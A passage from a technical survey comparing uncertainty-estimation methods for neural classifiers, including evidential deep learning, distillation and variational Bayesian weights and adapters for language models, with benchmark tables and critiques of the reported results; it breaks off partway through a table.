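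The density is hard to estimate with so many features. If 40,000 images were spread evenly over a six-dimensional cube, a smaller cube with a tenth of the side length would contain a millionth of them, or 0.04 images on average. With 640 features, practically no image has close neighbours to count, so the estimate depends on the assumed Gaussian shape. The method must also estimate a covariance matrix with 205,120 distinct entries for each class from about 4,000 images.

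### Results on CIFAR-10

DIP-EDL performs well despite these problems. The table compares it with an ensemble of five networks and with PostNet, using SVHN and CIFAR-100 as OOD data. The last three rows come from an ablation in which Carlotti and colleagues removed one factor of the formula at a time.

| Method | Accuracy | Brier score | AUROC, SVHN | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIP-EDL | 95.0% | 0.098 | 0.966 | 0.900 |
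| Ensemble of five | 96.1% | 0.059 | 0.963 | 0.907 |
| PostNet | 81.7% | 0.262 | 0.776 | 0.769 |
| DIP-EDL without the density | 95.0% | 0.083 | 0.501 | 0.504 |
| DIP-EDL without n | 95.0% | 0.765 | 0.969 | 0.900 |
| DIP-EDL without the classifier | 10.0% | 0.900 | 0.969 | 0.900 |

DIP-EDL matches the ensemble at OOD detection with one pass instead of five, though its predictions on familiar images are less accurate. The comparison with PostNet is less informative because PostNet used a weaker network. PostNet's AUROC on SVHN was also far below the 0.944 that Shen and colleagues measured for it, which shows how much these scores depend on the implementation.

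In the ablation, every image has the same S when the density is removed, and OOD detection drops to chance. Removing the classifier reduces accuracy to chance but doesn't change detection. The OOD ranking therefore comes entirely from a density model on the features of a conventionally trained classifier, and the Dirichlet contributes nothing to it.

The Dirichlet does change the predicted probabilities, because low evidence pulls them towards the uniform prior. Carlotti and colleagues measure this with a Brier score on OOD images, using equal class probabilities as the target. On SVHN, which contains images of house numbers, the score is 0.11 for DIP-EDL and 0.42 for the ensemble, so DIP-EDL is much less confident there. On CIFAR-100, whose images look more like the training data, the scores are 0.33 and 0.52.

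Removing the multiplier n raises the Brier score on familiar images from 0.098 to 0.765. Without n, an image of average density has one pseudo-count, which is the target of the exact ELBO. With ten classes and a certain label, this target has a Brier score of 0.74, close to the measured 0.765. The ablation therefore shows that the multiplier must be large, but not that it should equal the number of training examples.

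An experiment in which Carlotti and colleagues multiplied the density by factors from 0.1 to 10 also supports this reading. AUROC didn't change, and they count this as evidence of robustness, but multiplying every density by the same factor cannot change the ranking by S. As the factor grew, the Brier score improved steadily from 0.115 to 0.092 on familiar images but worsened from 0.060 to 0.199 on the unfamiliar images of SVHN. These results give no particular reason to choose n as the factor.

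DIP-EDL was less successful on spectra from the LAMOST telescope survey. The classifier had to tell galaxies from quasars, with stars as the OOD class. DIP-EDL and the ensemble had the same accuracy, 89.3%, but DIP-EDL had an AUROC of 0.679, compared with 0.743 for the ensemble.

### Distilling many networks into one

Distillation takes its measure of uncertainty from disagreement between networks. Bootstrap distillation, the remedy that Shen and colleagues propose, has three steps:

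1. Draw 100 random subsets, each containing 80% of the training data.
2. Train an ordinary classifier on each subset with cross-entropy, which gives 100 probability vectors π₁, …, π₁₀₀ for every training image x.
3. Train a single network to output α(x) by minimising −Σ log Dir(π_j; α(x)), summed over the 100 vectors and all training images.

The last step fits the Dirichlet by ordinary maximum likelihood, with probability vectors as the data instead of labels. Unlike a single label, 100 vectors carry information about the width of the Dirichlet. If the networks give "cat" an average probability of 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.05, a Dirichlet with the same mean and variance has S = 83. If the standard deviation is 0.2, S is only 4.25. The loss contains no prior, and no KL weight sets the width.

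When Shen and colleagues increased the amount of training data, the distilled network's epistemic uncertainty fell steadily, unlike that of the other evidential methods.

The scale of the uncertainty still depends on the chosen subset size. Two subsets that each contain 80% of the data overlap heavily, so networks trained on them agree more than networks trained on fresh datasets would. For the photograph with 1,000 labels, the observed frequency of class A has a standard deviation of 0.0145 across fresh datasets, but only half that, 0.0072, across random 80% subsets of one dataset. Subsets of half the data would give the right value in this simple case. Real networks also vary with their random starting weights, which adds to the spread. With 80% subsets, the width shrinks at the correct rate, 1/√n, but may be too small by a constant factor.

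The gains in OOD detection depend on the dataset and on how the networks are produced. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the average AUROC of mutual information over four OOD sets was 0.95 for bootstrap distillation and 0.94 for belief matching. The differences were larger with CIFAR-100, where distilling an ensemble of 100 networks that differed only in their random starts and training order averaged 0.76, against 0.71 for belief matching. Distilling random dropout, in which one trained network makes repeated predictions with random units switched off, was much less reliable, and its AUROC on corrupted CIFAR-100 images was 0.32, which is worse than chance.

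Most of the computation goes into training 100 networks before the final one. Shen and colleagues tried between 5 and 100 networks and found that using more improved detection, especially on CIFAR-100. The final network needs only one pass per image, but it learns the spread at the training images, so its output on an unfamiliar image depends on how it generalises, as in belief matching.

### Language models

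*Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation* (Nemani, Srijith and Kuśmierczyk, 2025) applies the same idea to text classification with Mistral 7B, a language model with seven billion parameters. It uses two slow "teacher" models for the distilled "student" to imitate. One classifies each text with several differently worded prompts and averages the answers. The other samples the weights of a small, fine-tuned part of the model from an approximate posterior. The student outputs a Dirichlet distribution and learns from the teacher's probability vectors by maximum likelihood.

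The student was 11 to 36 times faster than the prompt-based teacher on four datasets, and its accuracy was about the same or better. Calibration was less consistent. On questions from Yahoo Answers, the expected calibration error fell from 0.194 to 0.042, but on YouTube comments it rose from 0.031 to 0.097. A softmax student trained on the teacher's average predictions had a calibration error of 0.015 on the YouTube data.

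The student did not copy the teacher's uncertainty exactly. After training on Amazon reviews, it was better than the prompt-based teacher at recognising text from the other three datasets. Nemani and colleagues attribute this to side effects of early stopping and of the Dirichlet output, since a perfect copy could not outperform the teacher. On YouTube comments, average aleatoric uncertainty rose from 0.17 for the teacher to 0.57 for the student, but average epistemic uncertainty fell from 0.08 to 0.03. This contradicts their statement that the student increased both kinds of uncertainty.

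Even a perfect copy of the prompt-based teacher would not reflect how much training data there was. Disagreement between prompts measures how sensitive the model is to wording, which could be high after any number of examples. Sampling the weights comes closer to reflecting the amount of data, because a posterior over weights can narrow as data accumulate.

Nemani and colleagues also tested the KL penalty towards a flat Dirichlet with the weight-sampling teacher. Adding the penalty to the student's loss raised the calibration error from 0.010 to 0.053 on Amazon reviews and from 0.012 to 0.157 on Yahoo Answers. The teacher's predictions already provide a width for the student's Dirichlet, so the penalty only moves the student away from that width.

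Another variant fixed S at five times the number of classes for every input, which removes any information about how uncertainty differs between texts. On SST2 (film reviews) and YouTube comments, calibration was at least as good as with a learned S. Good calibration is therefore no evidence that a student has learned the right width.

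## What changes when the bound is placed on weights or hidden features?

Density methods and distillation both add the amount of training data to a loss that does not otherwise account for it. Another option is to change what the ELBO treats as unknown. If the unknown is the network's weights, every training example carries information about the same quantity, as every toss did for the coin. This is not true of a vector of hidden features, because each input has its own vector, so the loss again fails to account for the amount of training data.

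### One KL term for the whole dataset

Let w stand for all the weights of a network and p(w) for a prior over them, such as a normal distribution centred on zero. All the labels depend on the same weights, so the bound for n examples is

ELBO = Σ E_q[log p(y_i | x_i, w)] − KL(q(w) ‖ p(w)).

With a bound on the weights, the expected log-likelihood is a sum over n examples, but the KL divergence appears only once. Training code usually averages the loss over examples, which multiplies the KL term by 1/n. Averaging divides the whole bound by n, so β is still 1. Belief matching instead includes a KL term for every example.

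Suppose 70% of people label the photograph A, and a model with one weight w gives A the probability 1/(1 + exp(−w)). With a standard normal prior and a normal q, the best q gives that probability a standard deviation of about 0.12 after 10 labels, 0.014 after 1,000 and 0.0014 after 100,000. Counting the KL term once per label, instead of once for the whole training set, would keep the standard deviation near 0.2 in all three cases. If the training set also contains a second photograph with only ten labels and its own weight, the loss that counts the KL term once gives the first photograph a narrow distribution and the second a wide one. No single KL weight could do this if the bound were placed on the outputs.

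When the bound is placed on the weights w, the log marginal likelihood depends on how well networks drawn from the prior fit the labels, whereas in belief matching it is a constant. Exact inference for a new image then uses all the information about w in the training set, instead of returning the prior.

Weights are global unknowns in Wang and Blei's sense, so their concentration theorem could apply to them. But the theorem assumes a single true value, and swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes w without changing the classifier. A posterior over weights therefore has many equivalent peaks. Variational inference typically approximates only one of them, which doesn't harm prediction if the peaks really are copies of each other.

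### Training with sampled weights

The expected log-likelihood has no closed form for a deep network. Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, estimate it by sampling, with a method called Bayes by Backprop. Each weight has a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ = log(1 + exp(ρ)), so the network has twice as many parameters as usual. One training step goes as follows:

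1. Draw standard normal noise ε for every weight and set w = μ + σε.
2. Run a batch of examples through the network with these weights and compute the log-likelihood of their labels.
3. Compute log q(w) − log p(w), multiply it by the batch's share of the KL term, and subtract the log-likelihood.
4. Backpropagate this loss to μ and ρ, and update both.

The gradients for μ and ρ both use the usual gradient with respect to w, which is unchanged for μ and multiplied by ε/(1 + exp(−ρ)) for ρ. The density q adds small corrections.

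With M batches per pass through the data, each batch can be given 1/M of the KL term. Subtracting the whole term in every batch would count it M times. Blundell and colleagues preferred unequal shares, which also add up to one. Batch i gets 2^(M−i)/(2^M − 1) of the KL term, so the first batch gets about half and the last gets almost none.

They also tried learning the prior's parameters along with everything else and got worse results. A prior has few parameters and adapts quickly, so it fits the network's poor initial weights and then keeps the weights near those values.

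To make a prediction, we draw several sets of weights from q, run the input through each resulting network and average the softmax outputs. The disagreement between networks measures epistemic uncertainty. If two draws give (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), the average is (0.5, 0.5) and the mutual information is 0.368 nats. The average would be the same if both draws gave (0.5, 0.5), but the mutual information would be zero. Ten draws require ten passes through the network, whereas an evidential classifier needs one.

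### Treating only the last layer as uncertain

Harrison, Willes and Snoek (2024), in *Variational Bayesian Last Layers*, avoid most of that cost by putting a distribution on the final layer alone. The rest of the network computes a feature vector φ(x) with ordinary fixed weights. The weight vector for class k has a normal distribution with mean m_k and covariance S_k, so its logit z_k is also normal:

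mean μ_k = m_k·φ, variance v_k = φᵀ S_k φ.

The likelihood term in the ELBO is E[z_y] − E[log Σ exp(z_k)]. The first part is just μ_y. The second has no exact formula, because it averages the logarithm of a sum. Jensen's inequality gets round this, since the average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average, and the average of exp(z_k) is exp(μ_k + v_k/2). This gives

E[log p(y | x, W)] ≥ μ_y − log Σ exp(μ_k + v_k/2).

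Training needs no sampling, but it now maximises a lower bound on the ELBO, which is itself a lower bound. For two classes with mean logits 2 and 0 and independent variances of 1, the exact expected log-likelihood of the first class is −0.241, while the bound is −0.627. With variances of 0.1, the values are −0.138 and −0.177. Harrison and colleagues acknowledge that tighter bounds exist, but chose this one for its simplicity.

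The looseness affects the width of the posterior. Setting the derivative with respect to S_k to zero gives

S_k⁻¹ = (prior precision) + Σ c_ik φ_i φ_iᵀ,

where the sum runs over training examples. Precision therefore accumulates with data, as it should. Under the exact ELBO, however, c_ik is the average of p_k(1 − p_k), where p_k is the softmax probability of class k, whereas under the Jensen bound it is roughly p_k. For a class with probability 0.95 those numbers are 0.05 and 0.95. An example that the network already classifies confidently should add little precision to its class's weights, and the approximation credits it with about twenty times too much.

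Harrison and colleagues compared their method with several others, using a 28-layer network on CIFAR images. The table reports accuracy and expected calibration error.

| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 95.8% | 0.028 | 80.4% | 0.107 |
| Variational last layer | 96.4% | 0.022 | 80.7% | 0.040 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 96.0% | 0.033 | 79.6% | 0.127 |
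| Ensemble | 96.4% | 0.011 | 82.5% | 0.041 |

Placing a distribution over only the last layer's weights gives most of the benefit for very little extra computation, while a distribution over all the weights does slightly worse than no distribution. On film reviews, with features from a 175-billion-parameter language model, the variational last layer had clearly lower log loss and calibration error than an ordinary classifier when the training set was small, which is when uncertainty about the weights should matter most.

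The last layer cannot express doubt about the features, so it remains vulnerable to the feature collapse seen with PostNet.

### Bounds on hidden features

Blundell and colleagues draw the distinction that matters for the next family of methods: uncertainty in hidden units concerns a particular observation, and uncertainty in the weights concerns which network is appropriate. The variational information bottleneck, which Alexander Alemi and colleagues introduced in 2016, belongs to the first kind. An encoder maps each image to a normal distribution q(z | x) over feature vectors, a decoder predicts the label from a sampled z, and the objective for one example is

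E_q[log p(y | z)] − β KL(q(z | x) ‖ r(z)),

where r(z) is a fixed distribution that doesn't depend on the image. This has the same form as belief matching, with z in place of the class probabilities.

It also has the same difficulty at β = 1, where the objective is a lower bound on the log of ∫ r(z) p(y | z) dz, which does not depend on the image. With ten equally common classes, the objective's average over the dataset cannot exceed log(1/10), or −2.303. A network that ignores the image, sets q(z | x) to r(z) and gives every class a probability of 0.1 reaches that maximum. Learning to classify therefore cannot improve on the best value of the exact bound, and a useful bottleneck needs β below 1.

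Averaged over images, the KL term is at least as large as the mutual information between image and features, so penalising it limits how much detail about the input the features retain. For example, a classifier of cats and dogs can discard the colour of a sofa in the image without lowering the likelihood, and the penalty favours doing so. As in belief matching, however, the spread of z depends on the choice of β, not on the size of the training set.

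*Variational Classification*, by Shehzaad Dhuliawala, Mrinmaya Sachan and Carl Allen (2023), constrains the distribution of features across a whole class, whereas the information bottleneck constrains each image separately. A softmax layer computes the class probabilities given by Bayes' rule when the features of each class follow a normal distribution and all classes share the same covariance. Cross-entropy training fits the labels but doesn't require the features to follow those distributions. Dhuliawala and colleagues start from a variational objective that includes cross-entropy as a special case, then add a penalty on the difference between each class's features and the distribution chosen for that class. They report accuracy similar to that of a softmax classifier and better calibration.

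Harrison and colleagues found the mismatch in a second version of their last layer, which models each class's features as normally distributed. Its learned densities separated CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 with an AUROC of only 0.804. Re-estimating the densities from the trained features raised this to 0.893, the same as an ordinary network achieves with its highest softmax probability. The distributions used during training evidently described the features poorly.

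### What a factorised posterior misses

Bayes by Backprop gives every weight an independent distribution, because a full covariance matrix for millions of weights would be too large. This independence assumption can remove uncertainty in regions without training data.

Consider the model f(x) = a + bx², with standard normal priors on a and b. Suppose we observe f fifty times at x = −1 and fifty times at x = 1, with noise of variance 1. At both points f equals a + b, so we learn the sum precisely but very little about a or b individually. At x = 0, halfway between the clusters, f equals a.

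| Posterior | Standard deviation of f at the clusters | Standard deviation of f at x = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.10 | 0.71 |
| Best factorised normal | 0.14 | 0.10 |

Under the exact posterior, a can rise as long as b falls by the same amount. An independent approximation can't represent that trade-off, so it can keep the sum accurate only by making both a and b nearly certain. As a result, its predictions are more certain in the gap between the data than at the data.

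Andrew Foong and colleagues proved a related limit in 2020 for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. With a factorised normal posterior, such a network cannot in general be confident at two clusters of data and highly uncertain between them. Deeper networks can in theory represent this pattern, but variational training often failed to find it in the group's experiments. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use uncertainty to detect gaps in a dataset. The variational last layer avoids this particular limit because it keeps the full covariance within each class, but it does so only for the features the network has learned.

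### Why a smaller KL weight often predicts better

Also in 2020, Florian Wenzel and colleagues found that sharpening the posterior over weights, by raising it to a power above 1, gave clearly better predictions on an image task and a text task. They called the sharpened versions cold posteriors. If the original posterior were the right summary of prior and data, averaging predictions over it should work well without sharpening. They sampled from the posterior instead of fitting a factorised q, so the assumption that weights are independent cannot fully explain the result.

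Multiplying the KL term by β < 1 has nearly the same effect, because it tempers the likelihood. Wenzel and colleagues also raised the prior to a power, which makes a normal prior narrower.

Variational training gives an additional reason to expect trouble at β = 1, because the single KL term is a sum over weights, and the network in the CIFAR table has about 36.5 million of them. Narrowing one weight's distribution by 10% relative to its prior adds 0.0104 nats to the KL term, whatever the prior's scale, and doing this for every weight adds about 380,000 nats. By comparison, guessing uniformly on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images gives a total log loss of 115,000 nats. Maximizing the exact bound therefore favors leaving most of the weights as noisy as the prior over learning anything with them. With enough data, the likelihood would outweigh the prior, but 50,000 images are few compared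 with 36.5 million weights.

On CIFAR-100, Bayes by Backprop had a log loss of 1.611, against 0.941 for the ordinary network at similar accuracy. Such a large gap points to confident mistakes. Harrison and colleagues, who used β = 1 for Bayes by Backprop, suggest that its classifiers may be over-regularised, but this does not easily explain the gap, because an over-regularised network should be underconfident.

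Some defenders think the fault lies in the likelihood. Laurence Aitchison argued in 2020 that benchmark images have unusually clean labels because their curators discard ambiguous cases. If three annotators label each image and the curators keep it only when all three agree, a unanimous "cat" has probability π_cat³, so the likelihood should include the exponent 3. The cubes don't sum to one over the classes, and the remainder is the probability that the annotators disagree. Such an exponent can pass McAlinn and Takanashi's test if the data also record the discarded images. It would justify a pseudo-count about equal to the number of annotators, far below the 10,000 that belief matching used on ImageNet.

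PAC-Bayesian theory offers a defence of the KL term that doesn't depend on the likelihood being right. For a loss between 0 and 1, fix a number λ before seeing the data. With probability at least 1 − δ, every distribution q over weights then satisfies

E_q[expected loss] ≤ E_q[training loss] + (KL(q ‖ p) + log(1/δ))/λ + λ/(8n).

Minimising the right-hand side over q is the same as minimising average loss plus KL/λ. With λ = n, this objective is the weight-space ELBO with a bounded loss in place of the log loss. The theorem is about distributions over weights, so it applies directly here, unlike in the single-image case for which Deng and colleagues borrowed it. With 50,000 examples, λ = n and a KL divergence of 5,000 nats, the theorem guarantees that the loss on new data exceeds the training loss by at most about 0.225.

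The guarantee is of limited use for cold posteriors. A KL weight of β corresponds to λ = n/β, so the last term is 1/(8β), which rises to 1 as β falls to 1/8, making the bound vacuous. Tighter versions exist for networks with low training error. However, all these bounds apply to the average loss of networks drawn from q and do not establish that the spread of the networks' predictions is the right size.

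### An optimiser that learns the variances

*Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (2024) applies weight-space inference to large networks with an optimiser called IVON. Its training curves closely match those of AdamW, the standard optimiser that learns one value per weight, on GPT-2 language models of up to 773 million parameters and a 50-layer image classifier on ImageNet. The paper thus disputes the long-standing practical objection that weight-space inference trains poorly at scale.

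IVON minimises the average loss plus KL/λ. As Cong, Daheim and colleagues (2025) explain in *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning*, it gets the variances almost for free. Optimisers like AdamW already keep a running scale for each weight in order to adjust the step size. IVON computes gradients at randomly perturbed weights, uses them to estimate the curvature h of the loss, and sets each weight's variance to

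v = 1/(λ(h + δ)),

where δ here is the strength of weight decay. On a test run, the sampling and the update took 1.5 milliseconds of a step that otherwise lasted 167.

With λ = n and constant curvature, the variance shrinks as 1/n. But the implied prior has variance 1/(λδ), so keeping the same weight decay as the dataset grows also narrows the prior. The variance then shrinks even for weights that the data do not inform. A λ above n gives a cold posterior, which Cong and colleagues note can stabilise training.

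Matching AdamW addresses the complaint about scale but not the one about factorised posteriors, since IVON's q is also a product of independent normals. IVON is also unreliable in some settings. *Direct Message Approximation (DMA)* (2026), which proposes a competing method, reports that IVON diverged on 14 of 20 random seeds when training a network of 83 weights on 200 examples, even with the best settings from a search. A competitor's test on a tiny network is weak evidence about large ones, but one would hope to use small problems to check a posterior against the exact answer.

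### Adapters for language models

Most recent work applies the bound to the fine-tuning of language models. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a pretrained weight matrix W₀ and learns a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, LoRA learns 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. A distribution over so few weights is practical to learn, and its KL term is far smaller than for the full matrix.

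BLoB (Bayesian LoRA by Backprop) applies Blundell and colleagues' sampling method to the matrix A and learns fixed values for B. Cong and colleagues use IVON on both matrices. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a model with three billion parameters, on six sets of questions about common sense and science, treating each question as classification over its possible answers. The averages below include Laplace-LoRA, which fits a normal distribution around an adapter after ordinary training.

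| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 79.5% | 0.187 | 1.74 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 79.2% | 0.082 | 0.55 |
| BLoB, mean weights only | 80.1% | 0.109 | 0.65 |
| BLoB, ten samples | 78.4% | 0.054 | 0.52 |
| IVON, mean weights only | 80.8% | 0.133 | 0.80 |
| IVON, ten samples | 80.7% | 0.101 | 0.65 |

The variational methods greatly reduce overconfidence, and a single network that predicts from the mean weights already achieves most of the improvement in log loss. This improvement comes from training with noise and a penalty. Averaging over the posterior, the step that uses the learned uncertainty, adds a smaller gain and lowers BLoB's accuracy by 1.7 points. The IVON results also depend on setting the 10% of adapter weights with the highest variance to zero, a separate step that Cong and colleagues found essential to the improvement.

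They also tested colder posteriors at prediction time. On college-level science questions unlike the training data, multiplying λ by 5 raised average accuracy from 41.8% to 42.9% and left calibration error at about 0.12. The standard errors for individual subjects range from 0.5 to 2 points, so this is weak evidence for the cold-posterior effect.

*Scalable Variational Bayesian Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Orthogonalized Low-Rank Adapters* (Xiang, Li and Lu, 2026) combines a variational last layer with an adapter whose directions stay perpendicular. Ordinary adapters tend to collapse towards a single direction, which makes the features of different inputs too similar for the last layer to distinguish them well. Prediction requires one pass through the language model and some sampling at the end that takes little compute, so it is roughly ten times faster than with BLoB.

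On Llama-3.1-8B, Xiang and colleagues' method had an average calibration error of 0.055 over six datasets, compared with 0.051 for BLoB. Replacing the learned covariance with one computed from the exact curvature at the mean weights lowered the error on every dataset, to an average of 0.034. They explain that gradient training may not capture the local curvature precisely. A more specific reason is that the Jensen bound makes the posterior too narrow for confidently classified examples, while the exact curvature contains the correct factor p(1 − p).

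They present the bound as tight because its distance from a 50-sample estimate dropped from 8.27 to under 0.35 within 50 training steps. But the distance goes to zero whenever the variances do, so an overly narrow posterior would pass the same check. They also state that variational training without the extra step is better calibrated on all six datasets than the curvature method applied to an ordinarily trained last layer, but their results show this on four.

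Other methods put the distribution elsewhere. *Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) borrows a structure from Gaussian processes and reports cutting calibration error by up to 84% on models of 7 to 30 billion parameters, using about 1.2 times the training resources. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) switches whole ranks of the adapter on and off at random. A rank-8 adapter then has at most 256 versions, so the distribution is far simpler than one over every weight.

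In the broadest comparison, *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026) ran these methods on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and found smaller gains. On a standard question set, BLoB was hardly better than temperature scaling, which rescales an ordinary adapter's confidence by a single number fitted to validation data. They attribute this partly to the benchmarks, because fine-tuning barely changes accuracy on many of them. On the harder version of a set of science exam questions, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 91.2% to 91.8%.

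Samplawski and colleagues also varied the size of the training set, using nested subsets of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning. With few examples, the Bayesian methods had better uncertainty scores than point estimates, but the scores of all the methods converged as the set grew. The weight-space bound predicts this pattern because the posterior narrows with more data, so the sampled networks agree more and their average approaches a single network's prediction. The evidence is indirect, since the study compared scores and did not measure the posterior's width. The posterior also covers only the adapter, so the method treats anything the frozen model got wrong in pretraining as certain.

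The methods did best at choosing which examples to label. In this test, an eight-billion-parameter model had to match each plot with its formula. It started with ten labelled plots and repeatedly picked ten more to be labelled. Every Bayesian method except Laplace-LoRA reached a lower log loss than the point estimates.

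## Do classifiers trained with the bound have better measured uncertainty?

In 2020, belief matching produced much better calibrated probabilities than an ordinary softmax. Newer methods based on the bound have strong reported results on out-of-distribution detection, but these are often due to weak baselines or to components that don't come from the bound. A good detection score is also weak evidence that the Dirichlet has the right width.

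### Belief matching against the softmax

Joo and colleagues trained 18-layer and 50-layer networks five times each on 40,000 images and used another 10,000 to choose the KL weight β. With 18 layers, belief matching lowered the test error from 6.13% to 5.93% on CIFAR-10 and from 26.44% to 24.19% on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, in a single run, it lowered the error of a 101-layer network from 20.72% to 20.23%.

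Calibration improved much more. The table gives the ECE of the 50-layer network. The dropout row uses the average of 100 predictions from a network with dropout in every layer.

| Method | ECE, CIFAR-10 | ECE, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.038 | 0.135 |
| Dropout | 0.015 | 0.098 |
| Belief matching | 0.017 | 0.043 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.010 | 0.035 |

Belief matching achieved most of the ensemble's improvement with one network and one pass per image. Dropout needed 100 passes and raised the error rate on CIFAR-100 by 1.7 points.

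The KL weight probably explains much of this, because it limits how confident even an ideal network can be. Joo and colleagues did not compare belief matching with label smoothing, which imposes the same kind of limit, or with temperature scaling. They object that methods like temperature scaling often need extra data for tuning, but they also held out 10,000 images to choose β.

For OOD inputs, they plotted the entropy of the predictions but gave no AUROC. A belief-matching network trained on CIFAR-100 gave many house-number images an entropy near the maximum, while the softmax network's entropies covered the whole range. Entropy, accuracy and ECE depend only on the mean of the Dirichlet, so these experiments do not test the total concentration S.

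### VI-EDL on CIFAR-10

Tang and colleagues did test vacuity, a score based on S. They trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with each method and used vacuity to detect three kinds of unfamiliar image: house numbers (SVHN), flowers, and the other object classes of CIFAR-100. The results are averages over five runs. F-EDL (flexible evidential deep learning), introduced by Taeseong Yoon and Heeyoung Kim in 2025, replaces the Dirichlet with a weighted mixture of Dirichlets.

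| Method | Accuracy | AUROC, SVHN | AUROC, flowers | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | FPR95, SVHN | FPR95, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 82.9% | 0.838 | 0.809 | 0.727 | 79.3% | 87.3% |
| EDL | 82.0% | 0.804 | 0.822 | 0.826 | 90.5% | 70.6% |
| Re-EDL | 90.1% | 0.909 | 0.865 | 0.874 | 57.7% | 57.7% |
| F-EDL | 89.3% | 0.822 | 0.873 | 0.873 | 45.4% | 61.4% |
| Ensemble of five | 91.1% | 0.873 | 0.841 | 0.843 | 53.9% | 60.0% |
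| VI-EDL | 92.3% | 0.936 | 0.879 | 0.876 | 19.1% | 65.6% |

VI-EDL has the highest AUROC in every column, but only its lead on SVHN is large. On CIFAR-100 its AUROC beats Re-EDL's by less than 0.002, and its FPR95 is worse than that of Re-EDL, F-EDL and the ensemble. Re-EDL's results are awkward for the theory behind VI-EDL, whose main contribution is a stronger KL term. Re-EDL drops that term altogether and still comes within 0.014 of VI-EDL's AUROC on two of the three tests.

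Two of the paper's averages are wrong. It reports a mean AUROC of 0.913 for VI-EDL and 0.896 for Re-EDL, but the columns average 0.897 and 0.883. VI-EDL still has the highest average.

The weak baselines are a bigger problem. The softmax network reached 82.9% accuracy, but Joo and colleagues got 93.9% from an 18-layer softmax network, which also beats VI-EDL's 92.3%. The ensemble in the table beats the single softmax network by more than eight points, while Harrison and colleagues' ensemble gained 0.6 points on the same dataset. Both comparisons suggest that the softmax network was far from fully trained. Tang and colleagues appear to have trained for only 30 epochs, in which case a loss that only speeds up training would also look better.

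### How much comes from the KL term?

Tang and colleagues removed VI-EDL's KL term and its cosine layer in turn.

| Components | Accuracy | AUROC, SVHN | Mean AUROC, three datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 66.9% | 0.333 | 0.534 |
| Cosine layer only | 80.3% | 0.815 | 0.795 |
| KL term only | 73.9% | 0.825 | 0.781 |
| Both | 92.3% | 0.936 | 0.897 |

The contribution of each component depends on which is added first. Adding the KL term raises the mean detection AUROC by 0.247 without the cosine layer and by 0.102 with it. Averaged over the two orders, the cosine layer, which does not come from the bound, accounts for about 52% of the gain in AUROC and 63% of the gain in accuracy. The KL term accounts for the rest.

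Even this estimate makes both components look more valuable than they would in a well-trained network, because the baseline is so weak. Without either component, the network classifies only 66.9% of CIFAR-10 correctly and is worse than chance at detecting house numbers. Chen and colleagues got 90.2% from the 2018 loss without its KL penalty.

### Blood cells, noise and fog

The largest differences appear on medical images. Tang and colleagues trained on BloodMNIST and tested on bowel cancer tissue, kidney cells and scans of abdominal organs. VI-EDL's mean AUROC was 0.753. The next best method, NatPN, had 0.648, while the ensemble had 0.517 and EDL had 0.299.

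An AUROC far below 0.5 means that a method separates the two groups but ranks them in the wrong order. On the organ scans EDL scored 0.153, so reversing its ranking would give 0.847, better than VI-EDL's 0.775. The EDL network generally gave organ scans more class evidence than blood cells. This fits Tang and colleagues' argument for the cosine layer, that an ordinary output layer turns large features into large evidence. Nobody could safely reverse the ranking in advance, however, because EDL ranks the groups in the right order on CIFAR-10.

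VI-EDL's results on the kidney cells, an AUROC of 0.763 and an FPR95 of 25.3%, imply that the network is overconfident about some of them. If the FPR95 threshold accepts 95% of blood cells, it rejects 74.7% of kidney cells. Each rejected kidney cell ranks as less familiar than at least 95% of blood cells, so together they contribute at least 0.95 × 0.747 = 0.709 to the AUROC. That leaves at most 0.054 for the 25.3% of kidney cells that the threshold accepts. On average, these must look more familiar to the network than almost four fifths of the blood cells do, so a doctor who relied on vacuity would get no warning about them. (Under the other convention for FPR95, the misranked group is instead a quarter of the blood cells.)

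In another experiment, Tang and colleagues added random noise to CIFAR-10 images. VI-EDL's AUROC rose from 0.622 for the weakest noise to 0.986 for the strongest, and it was higher than every competing method's at each noise level.

Tang and colleagues also added artificial rain or fog to 1,000 photographs of roads. VI-EDL's mean vacuity rose from 0.413 to 0.581, a gap of 0.168 (the paper prints 0.138). F-EDL's gap was 0.065 and Re-EDL's was 0.030. These gaps are hard to compare because the scale of vacuity depends on the prior and the KL weight. A larger gap can also come with a larger spread within each group, and they report no AUROC for this test.

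### GEDL and its rivals

Liu and colleagues tested GEDL on CIFAR-10 with a 16-layer network. They measured detection by the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPR), with familiar images as the ones to detect. Precision is the share of accepted images that are familiar, and recall is the share of familiar images that are accepted. Unlike AUROC, AUPR depends on the proportion of familiar images in the test. Random scores would get an AUPR of about 0.28 when the unfamiliar images come from SVHN, which has 26,032 test images against 10,000 familiar ones, and 0.50 when they come from CIFAR-100.

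The table gives AUPR for two scores, the highest class probability and vacuity. The figures for RED and F-EDL come from single runs.

| Method | Accuracy | SVHN, probability | SVHN, vacuity | CIFAR-100, probability | CIFAR-100, vacuity | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDL | 83.6% | 0.789 | 0.791 | 0.843 | 0.842 | 0.129 |
| R-EDL | 90.1% | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.877 | 0.877 | 0.053 |
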